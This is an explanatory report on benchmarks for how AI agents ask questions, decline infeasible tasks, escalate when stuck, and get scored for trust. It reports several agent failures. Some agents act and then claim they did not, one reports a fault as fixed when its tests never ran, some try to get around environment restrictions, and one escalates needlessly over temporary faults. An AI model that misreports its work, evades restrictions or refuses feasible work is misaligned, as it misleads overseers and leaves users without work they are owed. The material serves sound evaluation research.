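Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions during simulated office work, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet, which looks far too late for questions about goals. But agents mostly failed at these office tasks even with full information, and the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. Asking more often did not go with better results, as Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%.

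### A test with hidden gaps

Some benchmarks let the agent ask only at the beginning. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for instance, a coding agent questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements, then must develop the software without further guidance. Real gaps often appear later, when the agent opens a file or queries a database. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests agents on such gaps.

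The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, and half are database questions from the BIRD benchmark, which the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Human annotators planted three to five blockers in each task, for a total of 1,131. About 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" in a racing database that never defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

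The annotators followed strict rules so that an agent could get past a blocker only by asking. A blocker must have a single correct answer, which the agent cannot find in the files or guess by trying likely values. This rules out common defaults such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them. Answering one blocker must not reveal another. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the models used for checking passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model did well once it had all the answers.

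The agent asks questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer; otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets the answer to one at most, and an overly broad question gets no answer. Measured against human labels, the model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it wrongly rejected about one valid question in eleven.

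To check that the gaps were hidden, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the tools for exploring the database. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, so an agent that asks all its questions before starting would miss most blockers.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores the questions with three figures:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions

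Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Suppose an agent faces five blockers and asks 50 questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and each resolves one blocker. The agent's recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The simple average of the two would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

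The formula penalizes excessive questions heavily, perhaps too heavily for some users. An agent that asks one relevant question and guesses the other four answers has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve all five blockers scores only 18%, although it is the only one of the two that can complete the task. A company's preference between them depends on the cost of its staff's time and the damage a wrong guess does, so an evaluator should publish precision and recall as well as the combined score.

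### Results for four models

Trinh and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, SWE-agent. The table gives the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied and then with only the tool for asking. (The text of their paper gives slightly different figures in places, such as 12% instead of 9.4% for the best result on software.)

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
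|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
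| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

Every model lost at least 50 percentage points when it had to decide what to ask, partly because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent with 61% recall that finds each blocker independently of the others would find all four blockers in a task only 14% of the time. With three attempts, the chance that at least one finds them all is about 36%, close to Opus 4.6's result on database questions.

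On software repairs, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest pass rate. It asked far more questions than the GPT models and wasted about three-quarters of them, but it also resolved more blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that all the models do worse on software because they have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill gaps with plausible guesses, whereas they are less likely to guess when working with the vocabulary of an unfamiliar database.

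### Failing to notice and failing to act

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing a gap in their information. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the database. Giving these models a tool for asking questions made little difference, because they rarely detected anything to ask about.

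Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, but submitted an answer anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these runs show sound monitoring but poor control. *HiL-Bench*, a summary for a general audience (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports this for 45% of the model's "alignment failures", meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is only nine of 20 runs, all on database tasks and without the tool for asking. With the tool it was eight of 20, so the pattern probably isn't just a result of having nobody to ask.

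Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed many gaps in the database tasks but asked broad questions, nearly two-thirds of which got no answer. On the software tasks, it asked less often and missed more gaps. To improve, the GPT models need to detect gaps, Opus 4.6 needs to act on the gaps it detects, and Gemini needs to ask more precise questions. The classification deserves some caution because Trinh and colleagues checked it against human judgment only through informal spot checks, although the judging model agreed closely with itself on repeated runs.

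### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, could improve an agent's questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others of each type. Each question that targeted a blocker added 0.3 points to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model also received between 0 and 1 point, equal to the share of blockers it had discovered.

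These rewards discourage a flood of questions. The agent with 50 questions would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8, or −2.6, while a silent agent would earn 0. But they favour asking when in doubt. In a task with four blockers, discovering a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 to the reward, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding an undiscovered blocker. A company with busy staff might want a stricter limit.

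According to Elfeki and colleagues, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database questions and 17 on software repairs. Precision, recall and the pass rate also improved. A model trained only on database questions also asked better questions in software repairs, and the reverse held, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting gaps it cannot resolve.

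The transfer between such different tasks supports the paper's conclusion, but every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so a model could do well partly by learning that something is always missing. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to include tasks with nothing missing and count how often the agent asks anyway.

### The harness matters as much as the model

The SWE-agent prompt tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. Commercial products may instead discourage questions. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these products, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 (*HiL-Dynamics*, 2026). With default settings, Claude Code passed only 3% of the tasks and Codex 7%. Both have a built-in way to ask questions but hardly used it, in some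 cases because the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and detailed instructions on when to use it. Codex rose to 53%, and Claude Code to only 15%. Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 when the instructions said it "MUST ask" and warned that it would otherwise fail. Claude Code responded better when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code. That rule does no harm in HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but in ordinary repairs the code often does, so the rule would produce many needless questions. A score for asking therefore applies only to the model and harness tested, and the company should test the set-up it intends to use.

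### Later models

Models have improved greatly since April. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The scores are unlabeled, but they and their margins of error are consistent with the share of the 300 tasks passed, presumably in at least one of three attempts. The leading models thus pass about as many tasks with hidden blockers as the models of early 2026 passed with full information.

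Models have improved somewhat less since the original paper than comparing its scores with the leaderboard would suggest. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.3% compared with 20%, while GPT-5.4's score barely changed. The testing probably differed in some way, so it is safer to compare models within the leaderboard, where Fable 5.2 scored 39 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, compared with 41.7% for Opus 4.7, although their margins of error overlap.

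A high pass rate does not show how many questions the agent needed, and the list of scores does not include Ask-F1. A company that wants to know whether Fable 5.2 would interrupt its staff too often has to count the questions itself. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

### Questions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex.

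Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, where the agent proposes a plan before starting work, may also affect how often it stops. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would ask more questions on complex tasks.

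The reasons for stopping give a better idea of whether the questions were useful. Claude itself sorted them into groups, and the most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
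| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were about vague or incomplete requests, the kind of gap that HiL-Bench mostly tests. Asking the user to choose between approaches may be useful if the user has a preference, or a waste of time if either would do. When the agent asked for test results, it may have been able to get them itself. Missing access is a fault in the environment, which calls for different tests. Almost a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of these probably came after the agent should have asked and didn't.

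The comparison also depends on how experienced the users are. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. As people stop checking every action, they will catch fewer mistakes before those mistakes take effect, so the agent's own questions become more important.

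### Combining a benchmark with usage data

Nobody can calculate recall from usage data alone, because a log contains the questions the agent asked but not the ones it should have asked. If Claude Code silently chose one of the two rounding rules and the user never noticed, the session would appear in Anthropic's figures as one without a problem. HiL-Bench includes a list of the questions an agent should ask. It also lets an evaluator give several agents the same gaps and see whether the answers lead to a correct result.

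HiL-Bench in turn cannot show how often real requests have gaps, or how people react to questions. Its simulated colleague answers at once and is never wrong, while a real supervisor may take an hour, misremember the rounding rule or start ignoring an agent that asks too much. Usage data also include the many tasks with nothing missing, where the agent should ask no questions.

A company can estimate both precision and recall from its own records. For precision, the people who answer the agent's questions can mark each one as necessary or not. For recall, a reviewer can read a random sample of finished runs, including those without any questions, and list every point where the agent needed information that only the company could provide, whether it asked or guessed. If the reviewer finds 20 such points and the agent asked about 12, its recall is 60%. The reviewer will miss some guesses, so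 the true figure is probably lower, but the sample will reveal mistakes the agent made without asking, which a count of questions would miss.

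## Testing whether an agent declines tasks it cannot complete

An agent that asks about the two rounding rules can carry on once it has the answer. But if the company has lost the billing data, or the repair is beyond the agent's ability, no answer will help and the agent should decline. A test of whether agents decline correctly has to catch both those that attempt tasks they will fail and those that decline tasks they would have completed.

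### When an attempt is worth the risk

The earlier rule for starting an unreviewed run takes a simpler form if G is the company's net gain from a success and C its net loss from a failure. An attempt with a chance p of success is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. If declining gains and costs nothing, the attempt is the better choice when

p > C / (G + C)

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent should attempt any task it has more than an even chance of completing. If a failure loses nine times as much, the agent needs a chance above 0.9. For the billing repair, G is $480 and C is $1,020 once the cost of the run is included, so the threshold is still 0.68.

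Declining usually has some value, because somebody else can then do the job. If declining is worth D, the threshold becomes (C + D) / (G + C). If an engineer would do the repair at a net gain of $100, the threshold rises to 0.75. If nobody else is free and leaving the fault alone would cost $300, D is −$300 and the threshold falls to 0.48. The right choice for the same agent can therefore change from one week to the next, so a fair test has to tell the agent what the stakes are.

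### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that they would gain $1 for a success and lose $1 for a failure, so accepting a contract was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 0.5. A model saw nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python problem. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and found out whether the code had passed. Earlier contracts and results stayed in its context, so it could learn from them.

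The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract. Perfect choices would earn $0.50 per contract.

To check that the choices followed the estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked in each group for an estimated chance of success above which the model accepted. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They were also above 0.5, so the models were averse to risk. For example, a model with a cutoff of 0.7 treats the next dollar gained as worth 43% of a dollar lost (0.3 / 0.7). This caution partly offset the models' overestimates. The prompt may have contributed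 to it, though, because it told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to take past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC, which measures how well they could tell problems they would solve from ones they would fail, rose only slightly. They could already do this to some extent, so a stricter cutoff raised their profits. Even after nine contracts, every model still overestimated its chances of success.

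This experiment tested competence, because all the problems had solutions. But it left out the 676 problems, 59% of the original set, that some models solved and others failed. A model could do well just by recognising problems that are hard for language models in general, so the experiment gives little evidence that a model knows its own particular weaknesses.

Most other benchmarks test whether agents decline infeasible tasks, which need labelling only once.

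### Removing the tools a task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, introduced a method called FeasiGen that makes infeasible tasks automatically. It starts with tasks that come with a fixed set of tools, and has three models attempt each one. If all three succeed, it finds the tools that every run used,

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools in the three runs, and removes them. Suppose three agents each credit a customer's account. One looks up the invoice, checks the refund policy and issues the credit. Another skips the policy, and the third searches for the customer first. All three used the invoice lookup and the credit tool, so FeasiGen would remove those two.

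The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four benchmarks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. More than half of the tasks wrongly labeled infeasible could still be completed with another tool, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

The test makes declining easy because its prompt instructs the agent to check whether the task is feasible before starting and, if a tool is missing, to reply with STOP and the tool's name. The prompt also forbids workarounds and answers from memory. The table shows five of the nine models, averaged over the four benchmarks. The combined score is the share of all tasks that the agent either correctly declined or, if feasible, completed.

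| Model | Completed feasible tasks | Wrongly continued on infeasible tasks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 47.2% |

The models that completed the most tasks were not the best at stopping when they could not complete one. On the customer service tasks from τ-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued 99% of the time. Failed runs used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early.

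It is less clear what the models did when they wrongly continued. Cheng and colleagues report that the models correctly completed many of the infeasible tasks (223 in GPT-5.5's case), and suspect that they had memorised the answers. But for every model and benchmark, this count equals the number of tasks on which the model wrongly continued, so it probably includes all of those runs, whether or not the answer was correct. In a manual check of 100 such runs, the model answered without using any of the required tools in 91. This breaks the rules of the test, but does little harm when a user asks what a word means and much more when a user asks how much a customer owes.

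### Why a test needs tasks the agent should attempt

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models, one to plan and one to carry out the plan. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% for the two models working alone. Planning may well expose a missing tool before the work starts. However, the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so the results don't show whether the pairs recognized infeasible tasks or were just reluctant to continue. To compute a combined score for each pair, the researchers used the executor's success rate from when it worked alone, which assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task.

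*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment, which makes one of them wrong to carry out. To pass, an agent must carry out the sound task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs. An agent that chooses at random, acting with probability q, passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

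Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the sound tasks but held back on only 65.4% of the tasks where it should have. Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. A company that loses a lot from bad actions would prefer Opus, but could not tell this from the pass rate for pairs alone. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others.

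Pairing sound and unsound versions of a task also helps separate restraint from ability, because an agent may look restrained only because it was unable to reach the critical action. Liu and colleagues therefore also computed how often an agent held back on the unsound version, counting only pairs where it handled the sound version correctly. The median agent still failed to hold back in 41% of those pairs.

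Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem, with agents passing 67% of pairs on average, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28%. FeasiGen covers only missing tools, so an agent that does well on it might still bill a customer based on two contradictory records.

An evaluator also has to check what the agent did, because its final message can be misleading. In 115 runs (2.6% of those on tasks the agent should have declined), the agent acted and then claimed it had not. In one task, several models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A judge that read only the final message would have counted this as a proper refusal.

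These figures may already be out of date for the best models because no benchmark in this section includes Claude Fable 5.2, which did far better than Opus 4.6 on tasks with hidden gaps.

### Training the harness to decline

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues found that their agent recognised 84.4% of command-line blockers but handled 40.6% fully correctly. They tried to close this gap by changing the harness, not the model. They made each blocked task by altering a feasible one, which they kept as a control, and built a second set of tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench.

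A second copy of the same model, GPT-5.5, read the results and proposed three new harnesses, with changes to the prompts and control code, in each of eight rounds. The best harness so far carried over to the next round. One search rewarded only correct refusals, while the other gave equal credit for each correct refusal and each feasible task solved. The table shows results before and after each search. The starting figures differ because each search ran its own baseline.

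| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, used in the search | Refusals only | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not run |
| | Refusals and solutions | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail, used in the search | Refusals only | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not run |
| | Refusals and solutions | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |
| Retail, new tasks | Refusals only | 25.0% → 25.0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |
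| | Refusals and solutions | 31.3% after | 59.4% after |

The rise to 93.8% was measured on the tasks that the search used to choose the harness, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved. There is no complete test of refusals on new command-line tasks. On new retail tasks, the harness tuned only for refusals handled no more blockers than before and solved 9 of 32 feasible tasks instead of 19. The other harness still solved 19 and handled 10 of 32 blockers instead of 8, but with one run per task, that gain could easily be chance.

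The harness tuned for refusals attempted all 32 of those feasible tasks and failed more often. The paper does not establish why, but an evaluator who counted only unnecessary refusals would have missed the problem. In a separate test, the agent became better at judging whether a task was feasible, with its AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.86. Evaluations therefore need to measure whether the agent completes the feasible control tasks, as well as whether it attempts them.

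Chen, Hayashi and colleagues also tested whether an agent could get credit for refusals written by its harness. One harness that could inspect the environment and write refusals itself produced valid-looking ones for 53 of 64 blocked tasks. A company may be happy with a correct stop from either the agent or the harness, but a check written for known blockers is no evidence that the agent will respond well to an unfamiliar one.

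Blockers that appear only during the work remained the hardest, and none of the harnesses handled any of the 11 new retail tasks that had them. A neutral request to reconsider may help. On the retail tasks used in the search, it corrected 58% of the agent's wrong judgments about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of the right ones. It also led the agent to refuse 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had judged correctly. The request showed no such benefit on the command-line tasks, although the researchers used different standards there before and after it.

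### How long agents continue once they are stuck

A refusal after 70 wasted steps is better than none, but a pass-or-fail score would treat it the same as a refusal after ten. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay with a benchmark called ImpasseBench. The researchers took 102 software repairs that an agent could normally complete and introduced one of 12 faults into the environment, such as a source folder the agent may not change. Not every fault applied to every repair.

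For each fault, the researchers listed what an agent must have seen before it has enough evidence to respond. With the protected folder, a refused edit is not enough by itself. The agent must also have seen who owns the folder or had a request to change the permissions refused. If t* is the step at which the evidence is complete, B the limit of 80 steps and N the number of tool calls after t*, the share of the remaining budget that the agent uses is

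S = N / (B − t*)

An agent that has enough evidence at step 8 and makes 36 more calls uses half of what is left.

Six of the faults needed outside help. In these runs, the eight models had enough evidence of this after 7.5 steps on average, but then made another 38.9 calls, and 34.0% of the runs used up the whole budget. The models could have ended the task and marked the repair as unverified. However, the 7.5-step average is based on what a careful reader of the record could have concluded. Some agents may not have recognised that they were stuck, in which case the problem was in monitoring rather than control.

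The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions to use it for faults the agent could not fix. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell to 6.7%, and later calls fell to 17.5. The evidence was complete at the same point as before, so the change came from how the agents responded to it. Because the researchers added the tool and the instructions together, the results do not show which mattered more.

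The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 had exhausted its budget in 87% of runs, and this fell to 14%, while the two GPT-5.6 models had never exhausted theirs. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only a fifth of runs. For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that detected patterns of failed commands and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a new set of repairs, the escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When an agent escalated, a script repaired the environment and let it continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

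Some agents also tried to get around the restrictions in ways their operators would not have wanted. In the paired runs, every detected attempt came after the evidence was complete. The share of these runs with a detected attempt fell from 3.9% to 0.7% when the escalation tool was available.

ImpasseBench's controls are the same repairs without a fault, and temporary faults that clear if the agent tries again. Success on the fault-free repairs did not change significantly. But in ten runs the agent escalated over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and handed over no work. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. This is mild over-refusal, which a test without temporary faults would not have detected.

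An escalation also needs a report that the person taking over can use. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as the judge, rated 74.1% of 3,149 handoff reports good enough to act on. Almost all explained the fault and the help required, but 35.7% were incomplete about what the agent had already changed or tested, so the person taking over would have to work that out from the files. The judge rated its own reports good most often (92.1%). It was not told which model had written each report, but it may still have favoured its own style.

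The billing agent that could not install a package shows that an agent can stop in time and still misreport the result. By ImpasseBench's standard, it has enough evidence to stop once it knows the package is missing and has failed to install it, at step 4. It stops at step 6, so it wastes almost no effort. But it reports the fault as fixed when it should report that it could not run the tests. The escalation tool did not help with this kind of fault. When a package was missing, agents ended 43.9% of runs correctly without the tool and 39.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

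### Building a test of competence

All these benchmarks count attempting a feasible task as correct, even if the agent is bound to fail. On the new retail tasks, the harness tuned for both goals declined none of the 32 feasible tasks and failed 13 of them. If the agent nearly always fails those 13, it should have declined them, but the benchmark would have counted each refusal as a mistake. FeasiGen's combined score also gives no credit for declining a feasible task the agent would have failed.

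A competence test needs labels based on the agent's own results over repeated runs. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar target for confidence, which is the model's average accuracy over repeated answers to the same question. It scores estimates by their mean squared distance from that average. The same average can show whether an agent was right to attempt a task. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

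1. Collect tasks that a person or a stronger agent has completed with the same tools and information, so that none are infeasible.
2. Tell the agent to attempt every task, and run it several times on each in a fresh copy of the environment. The share of successes estimates its success rate on that task.
3. In separate runs, state the values of G and C and let the agent decline. Repeat this too, because its decisions may vary.
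4. Count a wrong attempt when it accepts a task with a success rate below C / (G + C), and an over-refusal when it declines one above.

The labels will contain errors because each is based on a limited number of test runs. At the billing threshold of 0.68, the agent should decline a repair that it completes half the time. But it would still succeed in at least seven of ten test runs about 17% of the time, and the repair would be wrongly labeled as one to attempt. With at least 14 successes required in 20 runs, the chance of this error falls to 6%. The evaluator should also use separate runs to choose tasks and to score decisions. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in six, so a set of tasks chosen as "hopeless" after five failures will include some that the agent can sometimes complete.

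Mistakes near the threshold count for less if the evaluator scores decisions by how much money they cost. With the billing figures, attempting a task with success rate μ is worth $1,500μ − $1,020 on average. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical agent with 100 repairs.

| Success rate | Repairs | Value of an attempt | Attempted | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | +$330 | 45 | 5 over-refusals | $1,650 |
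| 0.7 | 20 | +$30 | 10 | 10 over-refusals | $300 |
| 0.2 | 30 | −$720 | 6 | 6 wrong attempts | $4,320 |

The agent declines 21% of the repairs it should attempt and attempts 20% of those it should decline, but the wrong attempts cost more than twice as much as the over-refusals. Its decisions earn $10,830 in total. Perfect decisions would earn $17,100, attempting every repair would lose $4,500, and declining every repair would earn nothing. Over-refusals might cost more than wrong attempts for a company that would lose far less from a bad repair. That company could recalculate the costs from the same runs, though the agent might decide differently if told the new stakes.

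The contract experiment left out the tasks needed to test whether the agent knows its own weaknesses. An evaluator can collect them by finding another agent of similar overall ability and selecting the tasks that only one of the two can do reliably. An agent that knows its own limits will decline mostly the tasks that it fails and the other completes. If it declines the tasks that only it can do about as often, it is probably judging how hard a task looks in general.

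The same method works partway through a task. The evaluator saves the environment and the record at a checkpoint, such as step 20, and runs the agent several times from there. The share of successful runs shows whether it was still worth continuing, which a success rate measured from the start can't show. Ten runs of each of 100 tasks would cost between $150 and $1,060 at the prices in King and colleagues' tests, and each checkpoint could add as much again. Checkpoints are therefore best saved for where a wrong decision does the most damage, such as just before the agent changes the billing tables.

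## Combining the measurements into a trust score

Testing an agent's confidence, uncertainty flags and refusals may produce a dozen results, but whoever decides what the agent may do usually wants fewer. Before combining the results into a trust score, the evaluator has to decide whether to publish one number or several, whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another, and whether to score the agent overall or separately for each kind of task.

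### Two agents and 100 repairs

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 billing repairs. Agent A completes 90 and flags nothing, so its 10 failures reach the company without warning. Agent B completes 75, but it flags 20 of its 25 failures and 10 of its successes. If staff review the 30 flagged repairs and catch every failure among them, they miss only the five failures that Agent B didn't flag.

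The company could also review 30 of A's repairs, but it would have to pick them at random. That would catch about three of the 10 failures and leave about seven. Getting down to five would take about 50 reviews.

The better choice depends on L, the cost of a failure that nobody catches. With the earlier figures, a good repair is worth $500, a review costs $50, and an engineer who takes over a failed repair brings a net gain of $100. Leaving out the cost of the runs, which is the same for both, the agents are worth:

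A with 30 random reviews: 90 × $500 + 3 × $100 − 30 × $50 − 7L = $43,800 − 7L

B with its 30 flagged repairs reviewed: 75 × $500 + 20 × $100 − 30 × $50 − 5L = $38,000 − 5L

B is worth more than A only if L exceeds $2,900. If the company has enough staff to review everything, A is better at any L, because reviewers catch all the failures and A completes 15 more repairs. At $50 a review, checking all of A's work pays off once L exceeds $400. B's flags are therefore most valuable when failures are expensive and reviewers are scarce. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

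The confidence measures can also rank the two agents differently. Suppose A gives every repair a 0.9 chance of success, while B gives 0.93 to the repairs it doesn't flag and 0.33 to those it flags. Suppose also that these estimates match the agents' actual success rates.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 75% |
| Failures flagged | 0% | 80% |
| Unflagged failures per 100 tasks | 10 | 5 |
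| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| Brier score of a constant estimate | 0.090 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Agent A has the better Brier score only because it succeeds more often. An evaluator can remove this advantage by computing 1 − Brier / [p(1 − p)], where p is the agent's success rate. The result is 0 for agent A and 0.40 for agent B. A trust score that uses the raw Brier score gives agent A credit for skill at the job, which evaluators should measure separately.

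### What an average can hide

Rabanser and colleagues combine three scores, each between 0 and 1, into an overall reliability score:

R = (R_con + R_pred + R_rob) / 3

R_con (consistency) measures whether repeated runs of a task have similar outcomes, actions and costs. R_rob (robustness) measures whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rephrases the instructions. R_pred (predictability) is 1 minus the Brier score. Only a third of the total therefore concerns confidence, and none of it directly measures flags or refusals. If A and B were equally consistent and robust, A would score slightly higher.

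Interpreting the formula also requires knowing the success rate. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails.

Safety has its own score, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out of the average:

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A violation means breaking a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes. Its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and E[severity | violation] is the average severity of the violations. Suppose an agent deletes the billing tables in one run out of 100, a violation of severity 1, and breaks no rules in the others. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If its other three scores are all 0.80, the equally weighted average of the four is 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent with the same other scores that never breaks a rule. A difference of 0.0025 would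 be easy to miss on a dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere cannot offset.

Even the separate safety score is an average. Four minor violations in 100 runs would also give 0.99, so the evaluator should report the number of severe violations as well.

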